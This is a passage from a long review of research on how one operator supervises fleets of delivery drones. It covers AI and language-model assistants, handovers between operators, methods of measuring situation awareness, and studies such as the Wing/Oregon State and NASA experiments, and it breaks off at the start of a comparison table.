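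Barr and colleagues built an agent that advised operators on what to do next. The researchers recruited 40 people, mostly technology workers and computer science students, to run searches with six simulated drones. The first group worked without the agent and provided examples of how people run a search. The researchers altered these examples to create about 1,000 simulated searches, then trained a model on them to predict the long-term effect of each possible action. The agent showed the operator the three actions with the best predicted effects.

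The second group worked both with and without the agent. With it, they found 20% more targets and searched 26% more area, while their workload stayed about the same. They adjusted search settings 6.75 times per search instead of 2.25, mostly on the agent's advice. Delivery operators have few such settings to adjust, so they may not see the same gain. In an early trial, the agent's messages had their own tab, and operators often missed important ones because they felt pressed to answer the drones' many alerts. This would probably happen in delivery too. The researchers then put the messages and alerts in one list, in different colours.

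An assistant is useful only if operators are willing to use it. For *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues from universities and NASA showed videos of deliveries with 6 and 12 drones to ten people with drone experience. They asked the participants how much of each stage they would leave to automation, from 0 for none to 100 for all. The answers averaged 84 for both the outward flight and the return, but 66 for the delivery itself, which wasn't significantly different from no preference.

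People who trusted automation more wanted to give it more of those three stages. Neither workload nor the number of drones significantly changed their preferences. Reported workload rose from 8.8 to 10.3 with 12 drones, just short of statistical significance. Ten people watching videos are too small a sample to rule out a real effect. One participant said six drones were already a lot and put the cutoff at four.

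### Language models as assistants

Language models let an operator ask questions and give instructions in ordinary words. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), a model planned drone searches and completed 94% of missions. When people reviewed its first plans and gave short corrections such as "Avoid the northwest quadrant", the model successfully replanned 97% of the cases they flagged.

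A delivery operator facing a storm could similarly type "bring back everything north of the motorway". The software should highlight the selected drones and wait for confirmation, because a misunderstood phrase could turn back the wrong ones. The software also needs to respond quickly. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with drone or robotics backgrounds watched recordings and generally preferred the paper's language-model interface, but delays on long sequences of actions made it less appealing.

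Vision-language models can also interpret drone imagery. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reports that people who used an assistant of this kind in simulated triage felt their workload was lower and rated the assistant as reliable. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns one instruction into a mission for up to five drones. Its developers ran 255 simulated missions but haven't yet tested it with operators.

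A fluent answer may also persuade people when it's wrong. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to review 20 verdicts, six of them wrong, on possible cyberattacks against drones. The group that saw only the verdict judged 62% of cases correctly, compared with 74% for the group that could explore the reasons on a dashboard and 71% for the group that could question a language model that used the same evidence.

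The language model helped about as much as the dashboard, but its users were less likely to stick with a correct first judgement when the verdict was wrong. The experiment used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model far weaker than those of late 2026. A better model might spot more of the wrong verdicts, though it could also make the remaining ones more convincing. Participants also reviewed events afterwards, without time pressure, so the experiment doesn't show how people would use such an assistant with a helicopter 40 seconds away.

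An assistant should make its limits clear, whatever technology it uses. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a requirement that a decision aid alert the operator when a problem is beyond the aid's capability. For a fleet assistant, a message that wind data is missing for a route may be more useful than a confident recommendation.

### Passing a drone to a colleague

When software can't solve a problem, another person may have to. The most detailed discussion of how this could work is Wolter and Davikoff's *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*. They led 13 pilots, air traffic controllers and a dispatcher through 25 imagined scenarios with large cargo drones. Delivery drones are smaller and fly for minutes rather than hours, but teams that share them face the same basic questions.

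Each drone needs an operator responsible for it at every moment. One operator can supervise a flight from take-off to landing, or different operators can supervise different phases. The cargo study assumed a division by phase and place, so that each pilot would know the local weather and traffic. A ten-minute delivery probably does not need three operators, so it would be more sensible for a company to assign launch sites to operators and have each supervise a flight to the end. Planned handovers would then happen mainly at shift changes.

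An unplanned handover could follow these steps, which combine the experts' suggestions with some obvious safeguards:

1. The operator, or software that estimates workload, signals that the operator has too much to do.
2. Software suggests colleagues who have time to spare and know the area.
3. A colleague reviews the flight and accepts or refuses it.
4. Software fills in a checklist with the drone's position, height, speed, faults, clearances, nearby traffic and, if it matters, cargo. The colleague verifies each item.
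5. Control passes at one definite moment. Both screens show the new owner, and the drone stops accepting commands from the old one.
6. The first operator stays available for questions.

The experts usually preferred to keep the problem drone and hand over ones that were working normally, because a colleague would need longer to understand the problem. The exception was busy airspace, where even a drone that was working normally might be harder to hand over than a faulty one in a quiet area. They also suggested that the original operator could keep the drone and pass on a task instead. In drone delivery, a colleague could phone the hospital about the helicopter while the original operator moved the drone.

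The alternative is to send every drone with a problem to a specialist. The experts gave little support to keeping a supervisor or spare pilots on standby, because it would use staff inefficiently. But delivery fleets may be large enough to keep a specialist busy. Ten operators with 50 drones each would supervise 3,000 ten-minute flights an hour. If one flight in a thousand needed help for 15 minutes, perhaps because the drone had landed in a garden and a crew had to find it, one specialist would be busy 75% of the time. The specialist would also get far more practice than the operators, who would each see a problem about once every three hours.

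Handing an urgent problem to a colleague may take too long. In the earlier queueing example, sharing drones cut the average wait by 45 seconds, but a colleague could easily spend that long working out what an unfamiliar drone was doing. A drone in a helicopter's path should therefore stay with the operator already supervising it, while a specialist takes less urgent problems.

Even a complete checklist leaves out some of what the first operator knows, such as a suspicion that the height sensor is wrong or a command that has already failed once. The experts proposed keeping running notes to preserve some of this. They also discussed having the new pilot watch before taking control and the old one watch for a while after, but didn't widely agree on it because it would limit how many aircraft each pilot could supervise. A handover can also reveal something the first operator missed. In Hobbs's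 account, a crew found an unsafe lost-link plan at a change of shift.

The group couldn't agree on when legal responsibility should pass from one pilot to the other during a handover. So if a drone crashed halfway through one, each pilot could reasonably argue that the other was responsible.

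## How situation awareness is measured

A good display or handover checklist should leave the operator knowing what matters. Researchers can't observe that knowledge directly, so they infer it from operators' answers, eye movements or actions, or ask operators how aware they feel. These methods often disagree, so a company comparing two control screens could choose a different screen depending on which method it used.

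### Freezing the simulation

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988, tests what operators know without looking at their screens. The researcher stops a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The score is the share of answers that match the true state of the simulation. The FleetScape researchers tested their pilots with SAGAT.

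*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examines 14 earlier reviews and recommends a fairly strict procedure. Operators should have three to five practice trials. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into a trial, and later ones should follow at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each trial should have at least two or three freezes, each lasting no more than two minutes and including about 10 to 15 questions. Researchers should score the three levels of awareness separately, because a good score for perception could hide a poor one for anticipation.

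SAGAT's main strength is that the answers are right or wrong and the operator can't look them up. But it depends on memory, so it penalises an operator who has forgotten a drone's number but could find it in a second. The questions may also change what they measure, because an operator who has just been asked about a helicopter will probably look for the helicopter when the simulation restarts. The method also needs a simulator, because real drones can't be frozen in flight.

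### Asking during the task

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator answers questions while the simulation keeps running and the screens stay visible. The operator gets a signal, such as a ringing telephone, and accepts the question when ready. The researcher then times the answer. A fast, correct answer suggests that the operator either knew it or knew where to look. The time taken to accept the question gives a rough measure of workload.

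Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, used SPAM with air traffic controllers. While controlling traffic, the controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up the telephone and another 4 to answer the question. When operators put off questions until they are less busy, SPAM mostly measures their awareness in quiet moments, when it may be at its best.

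### Rating oneself

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators judge their own awareness, usually after the task. The short version asks them to rate three things from 1 to 7: the demand on their attention, the supply of attention they had available, and their understanding of the situation. The score is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

The self-rated score runs from −5 to 13. The method is cheap, doesn't interrupt the operator's work and can be used with real flights. However, people can't take account of what they never noticed, so an operator who missed a helicopter may report excellent understanding, especially if nothing went wrong.

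The formula also mixes awareness with workload. If demand rises from 2 to 5 and nothing else changes, the score falls by three points, even if the operator knows just as much as before. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), a study of people who help automated vehicles remotely, SART scores fell as a second task made the work harder. Awareness may well have fallen too, but the formula would have produced some of that drop even if it hadn't.

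### Watching eyes and actions

Eye tracking uses cameras to record where operators look, how often and for how long. It gives a continuous record without asking operators questions, but it mainly captures perception, not whether an operator who looked at a helicopter's symbol understood the threat. An operator might also learn about the helicopter from a colleague and never look at its symbol. Moens and colleagues report that only four of ten studies found a significant correlation between eye movements and scores from SAGAT or a variant of it. Workload, lighting and glasses can affect the measurements.

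Researchers can also plant a problem, like the weather change in the Wing study, and see whether the operator deals with it. This comes closest to measuring what a delivery company cares about, but an operator's actions don't always show what they noticed. An operator may notice the wind and decide to wait, or may pause launches for an unrelated reason and appear to have noticed it. Each planted problem also takes careful preparation and gives only one result.

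### One operator, five verdicts

An invented example shows how much the measurement method can matter. An operator supervises 50 simulated drones in three runs with matching events. At 14:20 the wind at the north launch site is 17 knots and rising towards the 20-knot limit. Gusts have made three drones turn back, another has lost its link, and a helicopter is 40 seconds from drone 31.

In the first run the researcher freezes the simulation and blanks the screens. In the second the researcher asks the same questions with the screens visible:

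| Level | Probe | Correct answer | Screens blank | Screens visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many drones have lost their link? | One | Wrong | Right, 3 s |
| 1 | Which launch site has the strongest wind? | North | Right | Right, 2 s |
| 1 | Is the helicopter above or below 500 feet? | Below | Wrong | Right, 3 s |
| 2 | Which drone's route does the helicopter cross? | Drone 31's | Wrong | Right, 6 s |
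| 2 | How far below the limit is the wind at north? | 3 knots | Right | Right, 2 s |
| 2 | Why have three drones turned back? | Gusts | Right | Right, 3 s |
| 3 | When must launches from north stop? | 14:27 | Right | Right, 3 s |
| 3 | Which drone will need a command first? | Drone 31 | Wrong | Right, 5 s |
| 3 | Will north have enough free pads at 14:30? | No | Right | Right, 4 s |

With SAGAT the operator scores one out of three for perception and two out of three for each of the other levels. With SPAM the same operator answers every question correctly, in 3.4 seconds on average.

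The third run has no questions. The eye tracker records two glances at the helicopter. The operator pauses launches from north at 14:25, which is early enough, but never moves drone 31. Afterwards the operator rates understanding at 6, demand at 3 and supply at 6, which gives a SART score of 9 out of a possible 13.

This operator was following the weather but had lost track of the helicopter. SAGAT and the planted helicopter reveal this lapse, while the other three methods miss it. SPAM misses it because its question prompted the operator to check the helicopter, and nobody would give that prompt in normal work. But SAGAT arguably penalizes the operator too heavily for the lost link, because the operator couldn't have commanded that drone and needed only three seconds to find it.

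### Four methods, twelve controllers

Durso and colleagues found similar disagreement among real people. Twelve air traffic control instructors handled five half-hour traffic simulations. In two of them, actors playing pilots and a colleague made deliberate mistakes, such as reading back an instruction wrongly. The instructors then used SART, SAGAT and SPAM, each in one simulation.

The instructors caught only about half of the planted mistakes. None of the other three methods predicted how many an instructor would catch alone. Those who caught more alone didn't reliably catch more with a colleague, so the planted mistakes may not have measured a stable ability.

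The researchers also counted the control actions left undone at the end of each simulation. In the SAGAT simulation, instructors who answered more questions about the future left fewer actions undone, but those who answered more about the present left more. Four instructors who did well only on questions about the present left an average of 24 actions, compared with 8 for the two who did well only on questions about the future. Durso and colleagues suggest that attending to the present can reduce attention to the future.

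That would matter for delivery, since an operator absorbed in one drone's current problem may not anticipate the next problem. But the evidence is weak, because each instructor answered only three two-choice questions about the present and three about the future. The researchers counted two correct answers out of three as good, a standard that someone guessing would reach half the time.

### What comparisons of many studies found

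Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT and SPAM using 243 studies. Sensitivity here means the share of studies in which a method detected a difference that researchers expected, for instance between a good display and a poor one:

| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94% | 64% |
| Studies in which it harmed performance or raised workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
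| Average correlation with performance | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The 94% covers only the 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended. Across all 152 studies, Moens and colleagues report 85.5%, still well above SPAM's figure. SPAM was more intrusive even though SAGAT stops the simulation, probably because a SPAM question competes with the task, while an operator has nothing else to do during a freeze.

Researchers have disputed how strongly situation awareness correlates with performance. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) showed that Endsley had averaged only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the same papers, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Awareness would then account for about 8% of the variation in performance instead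 of 21%.

Endsley had also counted a study as showing that awareness predicts performance if at least one of its correlations was significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that, with a true correlation of 0.29 and a typical sample of 24 people, a single comparison has a 41% chance of being significant. A study that makes three comparisons has a 79% chance of at least one significant result. They suspect that Endsley's sensitivity scores have a similar problem, though they didn't recalculate them.

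In *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, a larger review of 77 papers, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021) found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. The researchers concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, replied that this analysis ignored how different aspects of awareness relate to different aspects of performance. They have a point, since knowing the wind speed shouldn't help an operator avoid a helicopter, and including such pairs lowers the average. But researchers should choose the relevant pairs before they see the results, because choosing the significant ones afterwards would make almost any measure look good. Endsley and Sasangohar still cite the 0.46 average,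 and their article doesn't answer the criticism of how Endsley calculated it.

The link is probably real but modest. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, also found a moderate association. A delivery company should therefore test a display's effect on both SAGAT scores and missed emergencies, because improving the first may not reduce the second.

Moens and colleagues call SAGAT the current gold standard, but note that all the evidence they found for its validity came from reviews by its inventor, Endsley. Those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers, which makes her authorship less worrying. A separate review, *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, found too little high-quality evidence to recommend any one tool as the most suitable.

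### How quickly pilots find a drone

Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) combined questions with eye tracking in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*. Five military helicopter pilots assigned tasks to simulated drones from a cockpit as the number of drones gradually rose from one to seven. From time to time, a message on a side screen told the pilot to look at a particular drone on the central map. The researchers timed how long the pilot's eyes took to settle on the drone after leaving the side screen. They reasoned that pilots would look straight at the drone if they knew where it was, and would otherwise have to search for it.

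| Drones | Timings | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.71 s |

Shillig and colleagues conclude that awareness declined once pilots had more than two drones, well short of the five to seven objects they had expected people to track. The results don't support this very well. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the median response time with four drones was close to the median with two. The researchers also take the wider spread of response times with six and seven drones as a sign of decline, but the times with two drones varied almost as much. They attribute a few very slow responses with two drones to too little training. Because drones were added gradually, pilots had also had more practice by the time they had seven.

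The paths of the pilots' eyes are more interesting than the times. The researchers describe awareness getting worse in roughly this order:

- When pilots knew where the drone was, their eyes jumped almost immediately to the right area.
- When they confused two drones, their eyes went to the wrong one and then straight to the right one. The wrong one was often a drone they had used recently.
- When they had a poorer idea of the position, their first jump was less accurate and they had to search.

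In one search, a pilot looked near one target, hesitated, then looked at another target and a waypoint before finding the drone. This took 0.5 seconds, about the median search time with two drones, so the time alone wouldn't have shown that the pilot was lost.

In delivery, confusing two drones could be serious if the operator then sends a command to the wrong one. Half a second of searching matters much less to an operator who has 40 seconds to act. The experiment measured only whether pilots knew where their drones were, and a pilot could know that and still miss a failing battery.

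### Is situation awareness a real cause?

Some critics reject the concept as well as the measurements. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) repeats a warning from the psychologist John Flach about circular explanations. In such an explanation, people lose situation awareness because they are complacent, and the evidence of their complacency is that they lost situation awareness. Similarly, after a drone hit a helicopter, investigators might blame the operator's loss of awareness, with the collision as their only evidence for it.

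Dekker calls "loss of situation awareness" a judgement made in hindsight. After an accident, investigators know which symbol on the map mattered, but the operator had to pick it out from all the others. Dekker reports that 85% of Australian investigators' accident reports in 1996 referred to lost situation awareness. In one criminal case, prosecutors argued that an operator who had lost situation awareness was negligent in causing two deaths. Dekker fears that the concept, which was meant to improve equipment, is now used to help convict operators.

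In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) had already questioned whether evidence could ever refute the theory. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend their criticism to the whole field of human factors, which they accuse of treating people as unreliable machine parts. They argue that systems work largely because people adapt when designs and procedures fall short.

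In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley replies that critics have misunderstood the model. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agrees and strongly endorses the concept as useful. Endsley and Sasangohar say that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already refuted the 2004 critique in 2008, partly by arguing that researchers can check awareness against the true state of the world. Another reply to Dekker, *Broken components versus broken systems*, argues that systems lose situation awareness, not people. If a helicopter never appeared on the map because a receiver had failed, it would be much better to say that the system lost situation awareness than that the operator did.

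Flach's objection is convincing when the accident is the only evidence that an operator lost awareness, but it doesn't apply to a probe that a researcher writes and scores before anyone knows the outcome. If an operator says that no drone is near the helicopter when one is, the answer is wrong whether or not a collision follows. Researchers can then test whether such mistakes predict poor performance. The correlations are modest, which shows that the mistakes can predict performance less well than the theory's supporters hoped.

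Hindsight is harder to keep out of the choice of questions. Whoever writes the questions decides what the operator should know, and with a large fleet that choice can determine the result.

### Measuring awareness of 50 drones

Durso and colleagues argue that good awareness sometimes just means knowing where to find information. They note that air traffic controllers can do surprisingly badly on SAGAT questions about information that they normally have in view. Similarly, a good operator supervising 50 drones might well fail to recall the battery level of one picked at random. An operator who could recite the position, height, battery level, link and current mode of all 50 would probably be paying attention to the wrong things.

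A measure for delivery operators should therefore treat information that is always on screen differently from details the operator looks up. Blank-screen questions suit the information that should always be visible, because operators won't search for a helicopter they don't know is there. It is fairer to test the details of a particular drone by leaving the screens on and timing the operator's search. The acceptable time should depend on the problem. If a helicopter is 40 seconds away, taking six seconds to find drone 31 is fine, but taking 25 would leave too little time to move the drone.

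The test should also include problems that the software hasn't flagged. If a drone turns red and the operator names it, the operator may have mostly been responding to the colour. A drone that drifts off its path while the screen still lists it as normal is a better test.

Researchers could also ask operators how sure they are of each answer. An operator who knows that the weather data might be old can check it, while one who is confidently wrong has no reason to. A self-rating can be useful for measuring confidence even if it is a poor measure of awareness.

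When several people share the fleet, scoring each person's awareness separately isn't enough. An operator can safely be unaware of drone 31 if a colleague is handling it, but not if each thinks the other is handling it. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) argues that teams of people and AI will need more complex models than those for one person's awareness. Moens and colleagues found few tools for measuring the awareness of a whole system.

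Situation awareness is also hard to measure during long, quiet shifts. Freezes every three to six minutes would interrupt a two-hour watch 20 to 40 times, which would keep a bored operator alert and hide the problem the researcher wanted to study. More realistically, researchers could plant one silent fault late in an ordinary shift, but they would need many shifts to learn much. If an operator misses one such fault in ten, there is a 59% chance that five tests would reveal no misses. Researchers would need 29 tests, or about six weeks at one per working day, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

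## Experiments with people supervising many drones

The experiment closest to real delivery work is the Oregon State University and Wing study, which Adams and colleagues published in August 2024. Its participants already supervised delivery drones for a living, and it combined questions testing their awareness with eye tracking, body sensors and planted events. The researchers say their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance. Other researchers, including some at NASA, still think one pilot can supervise only a limited, and perhaps small, number of drones.

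### Two hours of simulated deliveries over Dallas

Six Wing pilots took part at one of the company's training centres, using Wing's delivery screen and simulator. Adams and colleagues discarded a seventh pilot's results because the simulator had the wrong settings. The pilots had been in their current jobs for 18 months on average, though one had started only a month before. They supervised an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth, which was larger and busier than the areas they handled at work.

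Each pilot completed two 60-minute trials on the same day, at least an hour and a half apart. In the first trial, three pilots supervised 10 nests, with an average of 27 drones in the air, and the other three supervised 24 nests, with an average of 31. In the second trial, all six supervised 24 nests and an average of 76 drones. That average was about 90 in the first week of testing and 62 in the second, and the researchers couldn't find out why it differed.

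The left screen showed Wing's drones and a weather report. The right screen showed a traffic map and a chat window. The traffic map displayed the real aircraft flying near Dallas at the time, and the experimenters added simulated ones. Every trial followed the same order:

| Minutes | Event | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Routine deliveries | Keep watching |
| 10–20 | One crewed aircraft comes near | Watch it, without pausing |
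| 20–30 | Routine deliveries | Keep watching |
| 30–40 | Two crewed aircraft come near | Watch both, without pausing |
| 40–50 | Routine deliveries | Keep watching |
| 50–60 | The weather worsens | Pause launches |

The researchers told the pilots to pause the system if a crewed aircraft was low enough and was inside, or heading into, a circle on the traffic map. At work, the pilots can also order drones to land immediately. They rarely do, and the researchers left this command out of the experiment so that responses would vary less.

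### Workload, attention and awareness

The pilots wore a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone and a sensor band on each forearm. An algorithm combined signals such as heart rate, breathing, blinking, speech and muscle activity into a workload estimate from 0 to 100. Estimates below 20 counted as underload, and those of 60 or more counted as overload.

| Average result | 27 drones, 10 nests | 31 drones, 24 nests | 76 drones, 24 nests |
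|---|---|---|---|
| Workload forecast by the model | 78 | 78 | 92 |
| Workload estimated from the sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload rated by the pilots | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Viewing time spent on the traffic map | 53% | 55% | 60% |
| Clicks and other interactions per pilot | 181 | 344 | 206 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The sensors detected almost no difference in workload between the fleets. The pilots' own ratings were lowest with the largest fleet, and close to 14, the lowest possible total for the seven kinds of workload.

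The computer model had predicted that two crewed aircraft and a large fleet would be the hardest combination, with an average workload of 119. The sensors measured an average of 27, slightly lower than in the first ten routine minutes of the same trial. Adams and colleagues attribute the error to the modelling software and the lack of good workload models for this kind of job. The size of the gap means little, because 119 is above the top of the sensors' scale and the two scales may not match. The model's mistake about which part of the trial would be hardest is more informative.

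Eye tracking suggests why fleet size mattered so little. With 76 drones, the pilots spent 60% of their viewing time on the traffic map and only 18% on Wing's delivery screen. They clicked on the traffic map mostly to get details of a crewed aircraft. Rather than follow each drone, they mainly had to decide whether a crewed aircraft was coming too close, which takes about as much work with 76 drones as with 27.

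The awareness scores are less impressive than they look because some questions were easy to get right. In each ten-minute block, the researchers asked which aircraft in the outer part of the traffic map seemed most erratic. If no planted aircraft was on the map, they accepted the name of any aircraft. They also asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes, and later whether the pilot expected its operability to change in the next two. "No" was the right answer to both if the pilot had already paused launches when the weather changed.

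A pilot who noticed nothing, always said "no" and picked an aircraft at random would therefore have answered at least 14 of the 18 questions (78%) correctly. The single planted aircraft appeared, on average, about half a minute after the question about erratic aircraft, so in many trials any answer to that question would also have counted as correct.

The few harder questions are more informative. One pilot failed to name a planted aircraft in the two-aircraft block of both trials. After the weather changed in the first trial, the pilots got seven of 12 questions about the future wrong.

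### The weather update that four pilots missed

The weather report was a line of coded text on a slide. In the first trial, an experimenter replaced it with a similar line in which the wind had risen from 12 to 22 knots. No alarm marked the change. Four of the six pilots hadn't paused launches when the researchers questioned them about two minutes later, and three still hadn't after more than five minutes. The pilots did much better in the second trial, when the new report showed low cloud instead of stronger wind, although one of the four again answered wrongly more than five minutes after the update.

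Adams and colleagues think the pilots didn't notice the new text. They attribute the improvement to learning and to better briefings, since they hadn't told the first two pilots when to expect an update. The pilots also lacked Wing's usual weather tools. These explanations are plausible, and real weather reports arrive at roughly known times, but a briefing about the timetable wouldn't help a pilot notice a sudden gust, which can come at any time.

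This lapse shows that pilots can have a comfortable workload, answer 93% of awareness questions correctly and still respond slowly to the only event that required a command. It happened mostly with the smaller fleets, so it isn't evidence that more drones make pilots miss things.

### Did the results debunk the older view?

The study has several strengths. The participants were working pilots using their normal delivery screen, and the researchers did more than ask them how busy they felt. The average workloads were also almost identical, which is more convincing than a larger difference that wasn't statistically significant. Within the second trial, the pilots with 90 drones had about the same workload as those with 62. Practice can't explain that result, but there were only three pilots in each group.

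A bigger problem with the main comparison is that every pilot supervised the smaller fleet first. Many said the start of the first trial felt harder because they didn't know what to expect. Practice could have made the second trial easier and hidden the extra work of supervising a larger fleet. Giving half the pilots the larger fleet first would have separated the two effects. The encounters also changed along with the fleet, because the researchers used different crewed aircraft in the second trial so that pilots wouldn't recognise them.

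Six people can be enough to measure workload, which the sensors recorded throughout. Adams and colleagues calculated an 89% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They found one small but statistically reliable effect of fleet size, a rise in workload with the larger fleet towards the end of the two-aircraft block. The study was far too small to measure how often pilots miss an emergency, since it included only 12 hours of supervision and 12 events that required a command, all of them weather updates.

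The most serious limitation is that the experiment left out the situations in which fleet size was most likely to matter. The pilots had no land-now command and could only pause the whole system, and the experimenters planted no faults in individual drones. Choosing which of 76 drones to land, or finding the one with a failing motor, could easily be harder than with 27.

Wing's role in the study is another reason for some caution. The company provided the pilots, the simulator and the written procedures, and its staff triggered the encounters with crewed aircraft. It would benefit if regulators accepted larger fleets. Funding came through the Universities Space Research Association, and Oregon State University's *Aiming for Safer Skies through UAS research* describes the project as NASA-funded. Nothing suggests that Wing distorted the data, but employees may be unusually attentive when they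 know researchers are watching them on their employer's premises.

The researchers claim more than their results support. The results suggest that supervising 76 drones is not noticeably more work than supervising 30 when pilots are attentive and decide only whether to pause launches, and the drones handle their own problems.

Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to test conditions they expected to make the job harder, such as a larger area, more densely packed drones and more varied geography. They don't appear to have published any results by December 2026. The university's October 2025 account of the delivery study doesn't mention a second phase.

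### Simulated shifts, robot swarms and wildfires

A26, the earlier FAA-funded project that Adams led for ASSURE, did not test any operators. Its researchers had planned an experiment with people but dropped it in 2021 to do more modelling, partly because no suitable control system was available. They simulated 8,875 delivery shifts in which nothing went wrong and 11,700 with a lost link, an emergency in the airspace or a mid-air collision.

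The number of drones and the number launched at once had the most consistent effects on workload, but most of the effects were small or close to zero. This result depends heavily on the project's logarithmic workload formula. ASSURE calls the number of drones a primary driver of workload. This is compatible with Adams's seemingly opposite conclusion two years later, because the number of drones can affect workload more than other factors do and still have only a small effect.

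Who dealt with a problem often affected the simulated operator's workload. Workload rose only slightly when the operator immediately handed a drone with a lost link to a specialist, and rose more when the operator handled the problem while still watching the other drones. An airspace emergency reduced workload because it grounded drones and left fewer to watch, so low workload is not a reliable sign that operations are normal.

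The model did not include simultaneous problems or problems that cause other problems. Its simulated operators did almost as well after short nights of sleep as after long ones. The researchers did not expect this and took it as a reason to try other models of fatigue. They found no studies of boredom or vigilance in drone delivery.

Industry experts told the ASSURE team that each drone would have an unexpected event about once a week and would usually handle it without help. At that rate, the 446 drones simulated in the larger Wing trial, including those on the ground, would have about 64 unexpected events a day, or about four an hour over a 15-hour day. Some of these would be lost links or faults in single drones, which the pilots in that trial never faced.

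Adams and colleagues also cite field work in support of the logarithmic formula. This work, part of the OFFSET programme of the US military research agency DARPA, looked at whether one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different kinds. Field work has the advantage over a simulator of exposing the supervisor to real breakdowns. But the robots in a swarm work together on a mission, while delivery drones make separate trips, so experience with swarms may not carry over to delivery drones.

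Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a wildfire simulation that had a very different result from the university's delivery study. Certified pilots each supervised four large uncrewed aircraft that dropped water or fire retardant. The pilots sent simple commands to each aircraft, answered radio instructions from an "air boss" and kept clear of other traffic. They could supervise all four, but their performance got worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two appeared at once from distant places.

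Adams discussed this research in July 2025 at a meeting of a working group on multi-drone supervision, whose members come from government, industry and universities. According to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), Adams said that communication demands, rather than the number of aircraft, drove changes in workload and performance. The two studies partly support this, since pilots had more trouble with four firefighting aircraft than with 76 delivery drones. But the wildfire pilots also had to command each aircraft, so the comparison doesn't show that communication was the cause. Supervising eight firefighting aircraft might also have been much harder than supervising four, the only number tested.

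### NASA Langley and the limit of four

The best-known case for a low limit on how many drones one person can supervise comes from NASA's Langley Research Center, working with the Florida Institute of Technology. *Autonomous aircraft ops may be limited by number of human operators* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that the researchers flew five drones at once, but each supervisor watched only one. They then ran simulations in which one person monitored several aircraft, and asked operators about still pictures of a screen showing up to 10 aircraft.

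The operators said monitoring 10 aircraft would leave them much less attention for the rest of the screen. They also said they couldn't monitor several aircraft at once and would need automation for the routine work. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to 10 "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new screen design.

Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation, told Aerospace America that the researchers had firmly indicated more than four aircraft would be a problem. That figure is her summary of research that relied largely on operators' opinions about still pictures, which are weak evidence for a limit. People shown a picture of 76 drones on Wing's map might also have predicted overload, as Adams's model did. Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA researchers, said the results may not apply to every kind of drone operation,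 because the number of aircraft one operator can supervise depends on what the operator has to do.

NASA has also designed a more direct test, which Chancey and Politowicz (2024) describe in *NASA Study*. The plan is to test 30 people who have flown aircraft or drones. Participants watch recordings of two or four simulated air taxis, and a memory task interrupts them for short or long periods. The researchers then test their awareness with SAGAT. They expected people to know less about four aircraft than about two, but had tested only eight participants when they presented the design in October 2024.

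Such interruptions are part of real supervision, but the Wing study didn't include them. Its pilots had a chat window but no messages to answer, and they didn't have to talk to staff at the nests as they would at work.

Chancey and Politowicz say "it depends" how many vehicles one person can handle. They list earlier results ranging from two aircraft to 12 missiles per person, along with Zipline's use of one operator for 24 drones.

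The demands on a supervisor can depend heavily on the job, as work with passenger and cargo aircraft shows. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a simulation by NASA and the air-taxi company Wisk in which one supervisor had only three autonomous aircraft. These flew among conventional traffic under existing air traffic control procedures, and the researchers measured how quickly the supervisor responded to communications. A delivery operator doesn't normally have to answer air traffic controllers on behalf of each drone.

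### What the two sides disagree about

The studies seem to contradict each other mainly because they gave people different jobs:

| Study | Who took part | What they did | Problems they faced | Effect of more aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
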